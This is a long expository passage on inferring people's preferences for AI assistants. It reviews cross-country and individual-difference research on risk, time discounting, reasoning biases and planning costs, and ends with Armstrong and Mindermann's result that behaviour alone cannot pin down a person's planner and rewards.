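Dislike of risk might have produced the same result, because B pays out less often than C. Anlló and colleagues tested this by giving participants the same pairs again with the points and probabilities written out. Participants now chose B about 60 per cent of the time overall, and more than half the time in every country. Most people could see that B was better when they read the numbers, so the mistake came from how they had learned the values.

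### Risk aversion when the odds are on the page

The written lotteries also included four choices between 1 point for certain and a gamble on 10 points. People chose the gamble 94 per cent of the time when it was certain to win, and 53 per cent of the time when the chance of winning was 25 per cent. In every country, people chose the gamble less often as the odds worsened, but the size of the drop clearly differed between countries.

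Anlló and colleagues summarised this with one parameter, v, which shrinks the larger prize:

value of a 10-point win = 10 × v, with v between 0 and 1

At v = 1 the ten points count in full, and at v = 0.1 they count the same as one point. A 25 per cent chance of 10 points is worth 2.5v, so a person prefers it to one point for certain only if v is above 0.4. The median v was 0.28 in the Chilean sample and 0.62 in the Israeli one, so the typical Chilean participant would take the certain point and the typical Israeli participant would gamble.

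The team fitted a separate v to the learned choices, where it measures how much people scale down a large payout they met in a high-paying pair. Adding country made the model of learned choices about four times less credible and the model of the written lotteries about 17 times more credible, on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. The two versions of v were almost uncorrelated across people (0.08), so someone's caution with written odds barely predicts how they learn from experience.

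These results suggest that a designer can share some components of the planner across countries more safely than others. Everyone in the learning task was trying to earn points, so choosing C over B was a mistake in the planner. An assistant that didn't know about this mistake would wrongly infer that people value a 25 per cent chance of 10 points less than a 75 per cent chance of 1 point, and therefore value 10 points less than three times as much as 1 point. Including the mistake in the planner avoids this error, and the evidence so far gives no strong reason to build a different version for each country. A single figure for risk aversion, however, would be wrong in at least some countries.

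It is less clear that risk aversion belongs in the planner, but the differences between countries more likely come from how people deal with written odds than from what they want. Economists often treat risk aversion as part of what people want, because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. That effect is negligible here, because 10 points were worth only about 4.5 euro cents on average.

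Li, Kumano and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing cultural impacts on regret and risk*, found a similar split among 117 people in Iran, China and the United Kingdom, who chose between pairs of wheels of fortune. Anticipated regret influenced choices in all three countries, but only the Iranians sought out risk. The evidence that regret works similarly across countries is weak, because its effect changed with the version of the task and only 19 or 20 people per country did each version. The Iranians' risk seeking appeared in both versions. They also reported less disappointment after bad outcomes than the Chinese participants did. If losing bothers them less, their risk seeking may partly reflect what they want after all.

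Choices with written odds have a common pattern, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979 as *prospect theory*. Most of their participants preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of 4,000. When the same sums were losses, most preferred the gamble. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the original questions. The results replicated for 94 per cent of the questions, though some effects were weaker and their strength varied between countries. This looks like a shared form with different parameters, but it may hold only when the odds and payoffs are described to people. According to Garcia, Cerrotti and Palminteri (2021), in *The description–experience gap*, loss aversion, a central part of prospect theory, does not apply when people learn the payoffs from experience.

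### What fifty people per country can show

Anlló and colleagues had about 51 participants per country. They had calculated that 46 would be enough to detect the learned mistake within a country, which is easier than comparing its size between countries. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points in the pooled data. If the same is true within each country, a sample of 51 gives the country's average to within about 8 points either way, so an average of 33 per cent is clearly below 50.

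A comparison of two such countries has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and the study has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of around 17 points. If people in one country made the mistake 60 per cent of the time and people in another made it 70 per cent of the time, the study would probably miss the difference. Testing all eleven countries together is more sensitive, but the results were borderline. The p-values for country differences in the learned choices were between 0.04 and 0.07, so chance alone would produce differences that large roughly one time in twenty.

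The study is therefore good evidence that the mistake exists in all eleven countries, but weaker evidence that it is equally common in each. The 2023 version of the paper called the effect a "hardcoded" feature of human cognition, while the published version accordingly says only that it is consistently present across countries.

The participants were also fairly similar. Universities and research institutes recruited them through mailing lists, flyers and online advertisements, and their average age was 24. A student in Rabat may have more in common with a student in Paris than with a farmer in the Atlas Mountains. Anlló and colleagues accept that their sample is not diverse enough to establish universality, and recommend comparing rural and urban people next.

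### Choices over time in 61 countries

Ana and the present-biased Ben differ in how they weigh time, which the lotteries don't measure. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between smaller sums now and larger sums later. In the United States, people first chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year. Those who took the money now were then offered $600 in a year, and then $750. Elsewhere the researchers scaled the sums to local incomes. They also asked about payments instead of gains, and about sums ten times as large. All the money was hypothetical.

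Ruggeri and colleagues looked for five *anomalies*, which are patterns that a person with a single constant discount rate would not show. The most common was gain–loss asymmetry, shown by 40.1 per cent of participants. They would take $500 now over $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. Another 13.8 per cent were impatient about small sums and patient about large ones. Present bias, the reversal Ben shows on payday, was also among the five.

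All five anomalies appeared in every country, and gain–loss asymmetry was the most common one in 49 of the 61. But only 54 per cent of participants showed any anomaly, which is why Ruggeri and colleagues call discounting "globalizable" but not universal. A planner model that gave everyone all five anomalies would fit very few people.

The team divided the variation among participants into differences between countries and differences within them. The between-country share would be 100 per cent if everyone in a country answered alike and only the countries differed, and zero if every country had the same mix of people. For the anomalies, it ranged from 2 per cent for the effect of larger sums to 8 per cent for present bias. Knowing Ben's country would therefore help very little in deciding whether he is present-biased.

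Differences between countries accounted for at most 20 per cent of the variation in overall impatience, which the researchers scored from 0 to 19. Particular countries can still be far apart, with averages of 7.1 in Japan and 14.1 in Argentina. Given the spread within each country, and assuming roughly bell-shaped scores, a randomly chosen Japanese participant would be more impatient than a randomly chosen Argentine about 8 per cent of the time.

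Collaborators found most participants in these samples by posting in online discussions, which favours younger and better-educated people with internet access. If such people are more alike across countries than other people are, the study may understate how much countries differ. The researchers also discarded almost half of the 25,877 original responses. Nearly a quarter of respondents failed a check that asked whether they would rather receive a sum now or pay the same sum in a year.

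### How much of the variation lies between countries

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) avoided this sampling problem in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* by using representative samples, usually of about 1,000 people per country. Their Global Preference Survey covered 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90 per cent of the world's population. It used the questions that had best predicted behaviour in earlier experiments with real money. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked people five times to choose between money today and more money in a year, adjusting the later sum after each answer. The patience measure combined these choices with people's own ratings of how willing they are to wait.

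Country explained between 7.0 and 13.5 per cent of the variation among individuals, depending on the trait. These figures understate the importance of country, because part of the variation within each country is measurement noise. People give somewhat different answers when asked the same question twice. Averaging over a thousand people removes most of this noise from a country's mean, so nearly all of it is counted as variation within countries.

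A simple correction is to divide the between-country share by the measure's reliability, meaning the correlation between a person's answers on two occasions. Falk and colleagues say this is typically 0.5 to 0.6 for single questions like theirs. The last column gives the shares corrected using that range.

| Trait | Between-country share as measured | Share after correcting for noise |
|---|---|---|
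| Patience | 13.5% | 23–27% |
| Altruism | 12.3% | 21–25% |
| Positive reciprocity (returning favours) | 12.0% | 20–24% |
| Risk taking | 9.0% | 15–18% |
| Trust | 8.2% | 14–16% |
| Negative reciprocity (punishing unfairness) | 7.0% | 12–14% |

The true figures may be lower, because most of the measures combine several questions and are probably more reliable than any single question. Even with a very pessimistic reliability of 0.33, the between-country share for patience would be about 41 per cent, so most of the variation would still lie within countries. Other errors inflate this share. If a translation slightly changes how a question sounds, or people in one country avoid the ends of a rating scale, the survey records a difference between countries that has nothing to do with patience.

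A share of 13.5 per cent is modest for an assistant's purposes. If an assistant guesses that each person has the average patience of their country instead of the world average, its typical error falls by about 7 per cent, or by about 15 per cent if the true share is 27 per cent. Whether it should use nationality this way is a separate question of fairness.

Averages still matter to a designer who has data from only a few places. Falk and colleagues found that the ten most patient countries were all in Western Europe or the English-speaking world. Average patience was 0.73 standard deviations above the world mean in the United States, Canada and Australia, and 0.21 below it in South America. A designer who estimated discounting from Western participants and applied the result everywhere would overestimate the patience of most of humanity. The complaint by Henrich and colleagues is clearly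 right here, at least about the parameters.

Adding a fixed adjustment for each country would only partly solve the problem, because the effect of age on patience also differs between countries. Patience rises until middle age and then declines in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, but declines throughout adulthood in the other countries. A model that learned the effect of age in Germany would therefore mispredict patience in many poorer countries, even with the right national average. Some relationships are similar in most countries. For example, women were more risk-averse than men in 95 per cent of countries, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

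A country's ranking also depends on how researchers measure the trait. *Universal time preference* (Rieger, Wang and Hens, 2021) compared ten national measures of attitudes to time, including survey choices, ratings of cultural values and walking speed. A single common factor explained only about a third of the variation between countries. Falk and colleagues' patience scores correlated at 0.63 with another survey's choices between payments, but at −0.54 with a measure of how much people thought their society should value the future, possibly because people wish for more planning where they see little of it. A designer who wanted a national value of k therefore could not take it from just any available measure.

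### Wants, planners or circumstances

Differences between countries count against a universal planner only if they are differences in the planner itself. In the Global Preference Survey, altruism and reciprocity are largely about what people want for others, and trust is at least partly a belief, as Falk and colleagues acknowledge. Only patience and risk taking are good candidates for traits of the planner, and even they are disputable.

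People may also understand the same task differently. Psychologists often measure fairness with games in which one person divides money with a stranger. Baumard and Sperber (2010), in *Weird people, yes but also weird experiments?*, suggest that results vary between societies because participants interpret the situation differently, not because of deep psychological differences. Two people with identical planners could divide the money differently if one saw it as a windfall to share and the other as a payment they had earned.

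Circumstances can imitate a difference in planners almost perfectly, as inflation shows. Suppose that prices in Ana's country start rising by 60 per cent a year. Her savings will buy less, so the reward for saving her bonus falls from 18 to 18/1.6 = 11.25. With her usual k of 0.25, she discounts this to 9, which is less than the 10 she gets from spending. She spends the bonus. An assistant that ignores inflation still thinks that saving is worth 18 to her, and estimates her discounting from

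1 + apparent k = (1 + true k) × (1 + inflation) = 1.25 × 1.6 = 2

Her apparent k is 1, the same as that of Ben, who is present-biased. The assistant might then offer to lock her money in a savings account, where it would lose more than a third of its value in a year.

The assistant could tell Ana and Ben apart by asking about the bonus a year in advance. Ana would compare 10/1.25 = 8 for spending with 11.25/1.5 = 7.5 for saving, and say that she planned to spend it. She spends because of inflation, and her choice on payday is consistent with her plan. Ben would say that he planned to save it, then change his mind on payday.

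Ruggeri and colleagues found roughly this pattern across countries. Higher inflation went with less present bias but stronger preferences for immediate gains, especially where inflation was extreme. One would expect this if people were responding sensibly to rising prices, but the questionnaire may have produced part of the pattern. Its largest later offer was 150 per cent of the immediate sum, which at 60 per cent inflation buys only 94 per cent as much as the immediate sum would have bought. Nearly everyone should refuse that offer, and a person who refuses every delay has little chance to show a preference reversal.

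The answers about payments are harder to explain. Someone who expects high inflation should want to put off a fixed payment, because the money will be worth less when it falls due. So should someone who simply discounts the future steeply. Yet in countries with severe hyperinflation, people discounted gains extremely steeply but payments no more than usual. Neither expected inflation nor steep discounting explains both results. Perhaps people who can't count on having money next year prefer to collect what they are owed and pay what they owe right away, though the survey does not test this.

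Other findings suggest that people's surroundings affect their patience. Discounting was steeper in poorer and more unequal countries, but a person's own income relative to the national median did not predict how steeply they discounted. People with more savings and other assets were generally more patient, apart from the very wealthiest. Any of these differences could reflect how safe it is to wait. Patience could also be the cause, since patient people accumulate more assets.

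Falk and colleagues tried to remove inflation from the comparison by telling participants to assume that future prices would be the same as today's. Country still explained 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience. If participants followed the instruction, expected price rises cannot fully explain the differences between countries. But people who have lost their savings may find it hard to set that experience aside when answering a survey, and they may have other reasons to doubt a promise of money in a year.

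They may also have formed a habit of spending quickly, in which case past circumstances have changed the planner itself. A survey that questions each person once cannot separate this habit from a response to current prices. An assistant that kept working with Ana after inflation ended would have a better chance of telling them apart. If she began to save again within a few months, she had been reacting to prices. If she kept spending, and still said each year that she meant to save, she would now need the same help as Ben.

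## What differs between individuals, and how stable it is

Most of the variation in patience and risk taking is between people who live in the same country. The simplest way to allow for it is to give everyone the same planner and vary only β, which makes some people more erratic than others but biases nobody towards a particular mistake. If people also have different biases, a designer needs several parameters per person, and if they use different algorithms, the designer needs more than one equation. The estimates must also be stable, because a number fitted to Ben's choices this month is useful only if it still describes him next month, when he may be making a different kind of decision.

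### Whether mistakes are random slips

One defence of human rationality is that the dozens of reasoning errors psychologists have documented are momentary lapses, which anyone can have when distracted. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, point out that if so, someone who gets one problem wrong should be no more likely than anyone else to get the next one wrong.

Stanovich and West gave university students several kinds of problem. In one, students judged whether a conclusion followed logically even when it was plainly false, as in "All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales walk." In another, they chose between two cars when a large survey of owners favored one and a friend's heartfelt story favored the other. Students who did well on one kind of problem tended to do well on others, with correlations between 0.25 and 0.40. Students with higher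 general cognitive ability also tended to do better. Stanovich and West measured this ability by scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. In an experiment with about 530 students, the combined score on seven tasks correlated at 0.55 with SAT scores.

These correlations rule out lapses that occur at the same rate in everyone. They do not rule out a separate β for each person, because a generally careless person would make more mistakes on everything. But under the Boltzmann rule, a person with any β of zero or more picks the better of two options at least half the time, so noise alone cannot make the worse option the majority choice.

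Answers to one of the problems break this limit. Students read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cared deeply about social justice, and ranked statements about her by probability. One statement was that she is a bank teller, and another was that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement cannot be more probable. Yet 81 per cent of 150 students ranked it higher. If this is a mistake, it is a bias in one direction, which a designer cannot describe with β.

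A single number for how well someone reasons would not be enough either. Stanovich and West found that cognitive ability hardly correlated with overconfidence or with people's tendency to project their own opinions onto others. *What intelligence tests miss*, from the British Psychological Society, puts the correlations between intelligence and various tests of probabilistic and scientific reasoning at roughly 0.20 to 0.35, which means intelligence accounts for only 4 to 12 per cent of the variation on each test. Some of the rest is measurement noise, but intelligent people can evidently still have many of the usual biases.

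### When a mistake is a different reading of the question

Critics of the Linda problem reply that many participants took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not an active feminist", because it appeared next to "bank teller and active feminist". On that reading, ranking the longer statement higher is reasonable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who devised the problem, tried changing the shorter statement to "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". The share of people who ranked the longer statement higher fell from 85 to 57 per cent, still a majority, so the critics' explanation seems to account for about a third of the errors.

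This matters to an assistant because a misreading changes the planner's inputs, not the planner itself. Suppose Ben sees an account advertised with "no fees for the first year", takes this to mean that it never charges fees, and opens it. He may plan exactly as Ana does. The assistant should explain the terms to him rather than conclude that he ignores costs that are a year away.

Stanovich and West propose a test to tell a misreading from a mistaken norm. If the textbook answer to a problem is right, people who understand the problem better should give it more often. This holds for the Linda problem, where the 29 students who avoided the error had SAT scores 82 points higher on average than the others. It also holds for a problem about a deadly disease, in which people choose between two public health programmes described either by the lives they save or by the deaths they allow. Students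 who made the same choice under both descriptions had higher cognitive ability than those who switched.

On other problems, students with higher cognitive ability do worse by the usual norm. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a test always detects it but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will give one true positive and about 50 false ones, so a randomly chosen person who tests positive has just under a 2 per cent chance of having the disease. Students who answered above 90 per cent had higher cognitive ability than those who answered below 10 per cent. Stanovich and West say such results may mean that the usual norm does not apply, but they also suggest that the students with low answers may not have reached them by the correct reasoning. The second explanation seems better here, because the arithmetic is hard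 to fault. If it is right, cognitive ability is an unreliable guide to who has understood a question. Able students may be better at guessing what an examiner has in mind, which would help them with the Linda problem whether or not they reason better about probability in daily life.

### Sorting people into types

Choices between gambles are easier to interpret, since the odds and payoffs are on the page. Bruhin, Fehr‐Duda and Epper (2010), in *Risk and Rationality*, used such choices to look for distinct types of decision-maker. They focused on how people weigh probabilities. Under prospect theory, people typically give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A simple formula for this is

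w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

where p is the true probability and w(p) is the weight a person gives it. At γ = 1 the two are equal. At γ = 0.5, a 10 per cent chance counts as 25 per cent and a 90 per cent chance counts as 75 per cent.

Suppose Ana has a γ of 1 and Ben has a γ of 0.5, and both value money in proportion to its amount. A ticket with a 10 per cent chance of winning $100 is worth $10 to Ana and $25 to Ben, so Ben will pay $20 for it and Ana will not. An assistant that applies Ana's planner to Ben has to explain his purchase by what he wants. It might infer that he enjoys gambling, or that $100 is worth more than ten times as much to him as $20.

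A single γ for everybody would describe neither of them, while estimating one for each person takes many choices. A *finite mixture model* is a compromise. It assumes that the population contains a small number of types, each with its own parameters, and that nobody knows in advance who belongs to which. With two types, which make up shares q₁ and q₂ of the population, the probability of one person's choices is

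P(choices) = q₁ P(choices | type 1) + q₂ P(choices | type 2)

A computer searches for the shares and parameters that make everyone's choices, taken together, as probable as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular person belongs to type 1:

P(type 1 | choices) = q₁ P(choices | type 1) / P(choices)

For example, suppose 20 per cent of people are like Ana and 80 per cent are like Ben, and a stranger is offered either the ticket or $17.50 in cash. People like Ana take the cash 80 per cent of the time, and people like Ben take it 20 per cent of the time. If the stranger takes the cash once, they are equally likely to be like Ana or like Ben, because 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 × 0.2. If they take it in eight of ten such choices, the probability that they are like Ana rises to 99.9 per cent.

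Bruhin and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to two Swiss experiments and one Chinese one, all with real gains and losses. In each, roughly 80 per cent of people distorted probabilities as prospect theory describes. The other 20 per cent weighed probabilities almost correctly and came close to maximising the expected value of their winnings. The model assigned people to one type or the other with probabilities close to 1.

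This is good evidence that people differ in more than noise, but it does not show that their planners have different forms. Someone who maximises expected value fits the prospect theory equation with γ set to 1, so the two types could be two regions of one parameter space. The clean assignments are also weaker evidence for separate types than they look. Each additional choice multiplies the odds in favour of one type, so with enough choices almost everyone is firmly assigned to the closer type, even if γ varies smoothly across the population.

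Grouping people into types may still be a useful shortcut. Ernst Fehr and colleagues sorted people into three types by how much they cared about other people's payoffs. Estimating each person's preferences separately predicted new choices only slightly better than using the three types, and people's types were stable over time. But the study was about what people want, and it is unclear whether so few types would capture the differences in how they plan.

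### The cost of looking ahead

A parameter such as γ or k summarises a person's choices but doesn't explain how they made them. In *Measuring the costs of planning*, Felso, Jain and Lieder (2020) tried to measure one of the causes, how effortful a person finds thinking about the future. They started from the resource-rational view that people stop thinking when further thought isn't worth the effort. Because they set the rewards themselves, they could use a Bayesian version of IRL to infer how effortful each person found planning, instead of inferring the rewards.

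Participants chose a route across a map that concealed the reward at each location until they clicked on it. The clicks made their planning visible, since a person who clicks only on nearby locations is not looking far ahead. A simplified version of the cost of inspecting a location d steps away is

cost = c₀ + c₁d

where c₁ is the extra cost of each further step. Suppose that c₀ is zero and that inspecting any location improves the route by an expected 6 points. Someone with a c₁ of 1 will inspect locations up to five steps away, and someone with a c₁ of 4 will not look beyond the next step. The method works backwards from the clicks:

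P(costs | clicks) ∝ P(clicks | costs) × P(costs)

Costs that would have made a person's clicks likely become more probable, and other costs become less so.

Felso (2024), in *Developing and Validating a Model-Based Method for Measuring People's Subjective Planning Costs*, tested the method in an experiment that varied people's planning costs. The method reliably recovered individual differences in the cost of looking ahead for around 70 per cent of people. That is encouraging for a new method, but the task was about as favourable as possible, because the rewards were known and people's planning left a record. An assistant that manages Ben's money can see his purchases, but not his rewards or the options he considered.

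The approach also suggests a third reading of Ben. Felso and colleagues found that people for whom considering future outcomes takes more effort may also be more present-biased. Ben may spend his bonus because he finds it tiresome to work out what it would be worth in a year, not because he discounts the future steeply. In that case, an assistant could help him just by showing him the figure. If he did discount steeply, he would spend the money even after seeing it.

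It is unclear whether the inferred costs describe people outside the game. Felso compared them with questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms, life satisfaction, regrets and planning habits, but they did not predict people's answers, though exploratory analyses found some smaller correlations. People may be poor judges of how much they plan, or the game may measure little more than how people play it. Felso leaves for future work whether the costs are stable traits and whether they vary with the context.

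### What each driver overlooks

People also differ in what they notice. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, model a driver who plans using a simplified picture of the road. Each object in the picture takes up attention, so the driver tends to include only those that affect the route. Drivers also have learned biases. Someone used to winters in North Dakota may look out for ice by default, while someone from southern California may ignore it. The probability that a driver plans with a particular picture C is proportional to

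exp(value of the drive planned with C − number of objects in C + bias towards C)

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, then tried to infer the biases from the routes alone. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. Drivers lost 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so they had a strong reason to notice parked cars whatever their bias. A bias that rarely changes what a driver does is hard to infer from routes. Missing it is harmless as long as the penalties stay the same, but the bias could matter on a road with different penalties.

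Ordinary IRL did badly on routes from a simulated driver who tended to overlook ice. It assumed the driver could see everything, and its adjustable parameters were the noise, the discount rate and an extra reward for driving on ice. Even the best-fitting version drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes failed to reach the goal. A more flexible reward function might have fitted the routes better, but only by attributing strange desires to the driver.

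The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, but it needed at least 12 minutes of driving from each. Banerjee and colleagues have not yet tried it on human drivers, whose attention may shift during a journey in ways the model does not allow. They also assumed that they knew the drivers' goals. Their results fall well short of what an assistant would need, because they show only that an observer could recover personal biases if people planned in this way and had known goals.

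### The same person on another day

Most of the experiments above observed each person in a single session. To find out whether attitudes to risk last, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, combined data on 579,114 people, with repeated answers to 358 different measures. They estimated the reliability of each kind of measure, which can be written as

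reliability = real differences / (real differences + random error)

| Kind of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-description | How willing are you to take risks? | 0.61 |
| Reported frequency | How often did you drink alcohol last week? | 0.60 |
| Behavioural task | Choices between lotteries | 0.25 |

The reliability of the frequency measures ranged from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks. The behavioural tasks were all unreliable, averaging 0.33 for investment tasks and 0.21 for insurance tasks. This is a problem for IRL, which relies on behaviour, because three quarters of the apparent differences between people in a typical task are noise.

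Bagaïni and colleagues found that a longer gap between two tests lowered the correlation less for behavioural tasks than for self-reports. The low correlation for behavioural tasks therefore comes mainly from error that is present from the start, not from week-to-week changes in people's attitudes to risk. By the formula, reliability is also low when people hardly differ. If everyone had exactly the same attitude to risk, it would be zero and a universal planner would be right. This is unlikely for lotteries, because Bruhin and colleagues found clear types. Their large number of choices averaged out much of the noise, but their result does not show whether people would still belong to the same type a year later.

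### The same person in another task

Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a person has the same attitude to risk in different tasks. If two measures have reliabilities r₁ and r₂, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂)

Two tasks that each have a reliability of 0.25 will correlate at only 0.25 even if they measure exactly the same trait. So a weak correlation between single tasks is poor evidence that people have a separate attitude for each task.

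A better approach is to combine many measures. Renato Frey and colleagues (2017) gave one group of people 39 measures, including questionnaires and games with money. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used to Capture Individual Differences*, which uses these data, notes that behavioural measures often agree poorly with each other and with their own results at a later date. Across the full set, however, a general factor, similar to the general factor of intelligence, accounted for 61 per cent of the variation that the statistical model could explain. People's scores on this factor correlated at 0.85 over six months.

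There does seem to be a stable general appetite for risk. But seven narrower factors accounted for the remaining 39 per cent, including separate ones for health, traffic, work, money and choices between lotteries. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* also mentions that Frey and colleagues found a substantial gap between how people behaved in tasks and how they described themselves. A designer who estimates Ben's risk aversion from lotteries may therefore have measured mostly how he treats lotteries. The general appetite may not help much with predicting everyday behaviour either, since *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* (2026) found that it only weakly predicts how often people take risks.

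Learning parameters carry over from one task to another even less well. Eckstein and colleagues used three games, and whether the parameters carried over at all depended on how similar the games were. In the butterfly game, players learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In the box game, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box changed from time to time. In the button game, they learned which button went with each picture. The table shows how strongly a person's parameter value in one game predicted their value in another, after allowing for age, with 0 meaning no relationship.

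| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and buttons | Boxes and buttons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after successes | 0.13 | 0.23 | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after failures | not estimated | not estimated | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | not estimated | 0.10 | not estimated |

Noise and the learning rate after successes carried over slightly between the more similar games. Nothing carried over reliably between the box game and the button game, which had the least in common.

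Measurement error cannot explain all of the variation in people's parameters between games. Eckstein and colleagues simulated players who kept the same parameters in all three games and ran the same analysis on them. In the simulated data, every parameter predicted its counterpart in the other games. Most of the human correlations were significantly lower than the simulated ones, so real people's parameters seem to change from game to game.

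In the button game, a failure always means that the answer was wrong, so it helps to learn quickly from it. In the box game, even the right box is empty a quarter of the time, so a single failure is only weak evidence that the box is wrong. Between childhood and the mid-teens, the learning rate after failures rose in the button game and fell in the box game, and both changes were in the direction associated with better performance. Young people may be getting better at adapting how they learn to the task.

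People did differ consistently across the games in how well they played. A single dimension, running from poor to good performance, accounted for about a quarter of all the variation in the data. People at the good end chose accurately, responded quickly and missed few turns. This resembles what Stanovich and West found with reasoning problems. It seems easier to find people who do consistently well than people who consistently use a particular learning rate.

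### Why a personalised model can be too coarse

These results create a difficulty for anyone who wants to fit a planner to one person and use it everywhere. A parameter for a given person in a given task has several components:

parameter = overall average + effect of the person + effect of the task + effect of this person in this task

A universal planner contains only the overall average. A personalised planner adds the effect of the person but is still wrong about any task that differs from the ones it learned from. If the task has a large effect, a universal planner that accounts for it can be more accurate than a personalised one that does not.

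Eckstein and colleagues' figures give an extreme example. The average learning rate after successes was 0.77 in the box game, with a standard deviation of 0.11, and 0.07 in the button game. A designer who predicted Ana's learning rate in the box game from the average for other players of that game would typically be off by about 0.11, compared with about 0.7 if they used Ana's own rate from the button game. Part of the gap arises because the button game needed a model with a separate working-memory component, so the two numbers don't mean quite the same thing. A designer who carries any fitted parameter from one setting to another runs the same risk that its meaning will change.

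A sensible correction is to start from what is normal for the task and then estimate how far the person deviates from it. The assistant can expect Ben, like most people, to be more impatient about pizza than about his bonus, and can use his k for money to guess whether he is more impatient about pizza than others are. This should work reasonably well for discounting, because a person's deviation for one good tends to carry over to another. It would help little with learning rates in games as different as the boxes and the buttons, because a person's deviation in one gives almost no information about their deviation in the other. In that case, the average for the new task would be the assistant's best guess until it had watched the person do it.

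## What a shared planner can and cannot reveal about people's wants

Suppose an assistant has watched Ben long enough to predict every choice he will ever make. Noisy measurements and parameters that change from task to task are no longer a problem. But Ben's choices still don't reveal whether he spends his bonus because he wants to or because he is impulsive. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies even in this case, whatever Ben does.

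### Any want fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose policy π names one action for every state. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with that policy if p(R) = π. Their theorem is:

For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so that p(R) = π. Ben, for example, may want above all to save but have a planner that makes him spend anyway. Watching him longer cannot rule this out, because the assistant already knows everything he would do.

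The possible harm is large. *Regret* is the gap between the reward a person could have had and the reward they get. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever the assistant does on Ben's behalf, under some reward function its regret is at least half the maximum possible.

Three degenerate pairs show how badly an inference can go wrong while still fitting every choice:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about Ben |
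|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and spends by reflex |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants exactly what he does and never makes a mistake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does and always picks the worst option |

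### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. By this measure, the degenerate pairs are extremely simple.

A program can recover the policy π from any compatible pair by applying the planner p to the reward R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. But a program that already has π needs only a few more lines to produce a degenerate pair, such as one that gives a reward of 1 for whatever π does. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

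A realistic pair is probably longer, because it has to include facts that the policy leaves open, such as which of Ben's choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. Armstrong and Mindermann mention that anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, which a realistic planner would also have to quantify. They offer the claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a "reasonable" pair.

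The problem would remain even if the conjecture were false. For any planner p, there is a planner −p that does with any R what p does with −R. If (p, R) fits Ben's behaviour, so does (−p, −R). Switching to the second pair adds only two minus signs to the description, so a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish what Ben wants from its exact opposite.

Other definitions of simplicity do not seem to help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that similar results hold when a program's running time also counts toward its complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the three pairs in the table, but not a mixture that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which Ben's true planner and reward have the shortest program, but they would already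 need to know that planner and reward.

### Adding more people

Armstrong and Mindermann consider one person at a time. The following extension to several people uses their definitions but is not from their paper.

Suppose Ana and Ben share a planner p but behave differently. Their rewards must satisfy

p(R_Ana) = π_Ana and p(R_Ben) = π_Ben

An indifferent planner can no longer fit, because it produces the same policy for everyone. A greedy planner still fits if Ana's reward function gives 1 for whatever Ana does and Ben's gives 1 for whatever Ben does. The sign-flipped version also fits, since one planner can make everyone pursue the opposite of their reward.

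Assuming that Ana and Ben share a planner p rules out only that they have exactly the same reward function. If they did, p would give them the same policy, but they behave differently. If their reward functions differ at all, even if only because saving is worth 18 to Ana and 18.01 to Ben, a shared planner could return π_Ana for hers, π_Ben for his, and any policy for other reward functions. The same holds for a million people, so without further restrictions, a shared planner implies only that people who behave differently do not want exactly the same things.

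A long but realistic planner has to appear in the program only once, however many people it covers. This doesn't make simplicity more useful as people are added, because the greedy explanation saves length in the same way. The shortest program that produces everyone's policy will use whatever patterns people have in common, and may even contain the true planner as a subroutine. The greedy explanation needs only that program and an instruction to reward each person for what they do.

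### Adding more environments

The greedy explanation only restates what a person does, so it ought to fail when their behaviour changes while their wants stay the same. Suppose Ana saves her bonus when her bank is sound and spends it when the bank is about to collapse. Her state ("the bonus has arrived") and her two possible actions are the same in both cases, and only the consequences of saving differ. A greedy planner chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. If Ana's reward function stays fixed, the planner must choose the same action both times, so it cannot fit her behaviour.

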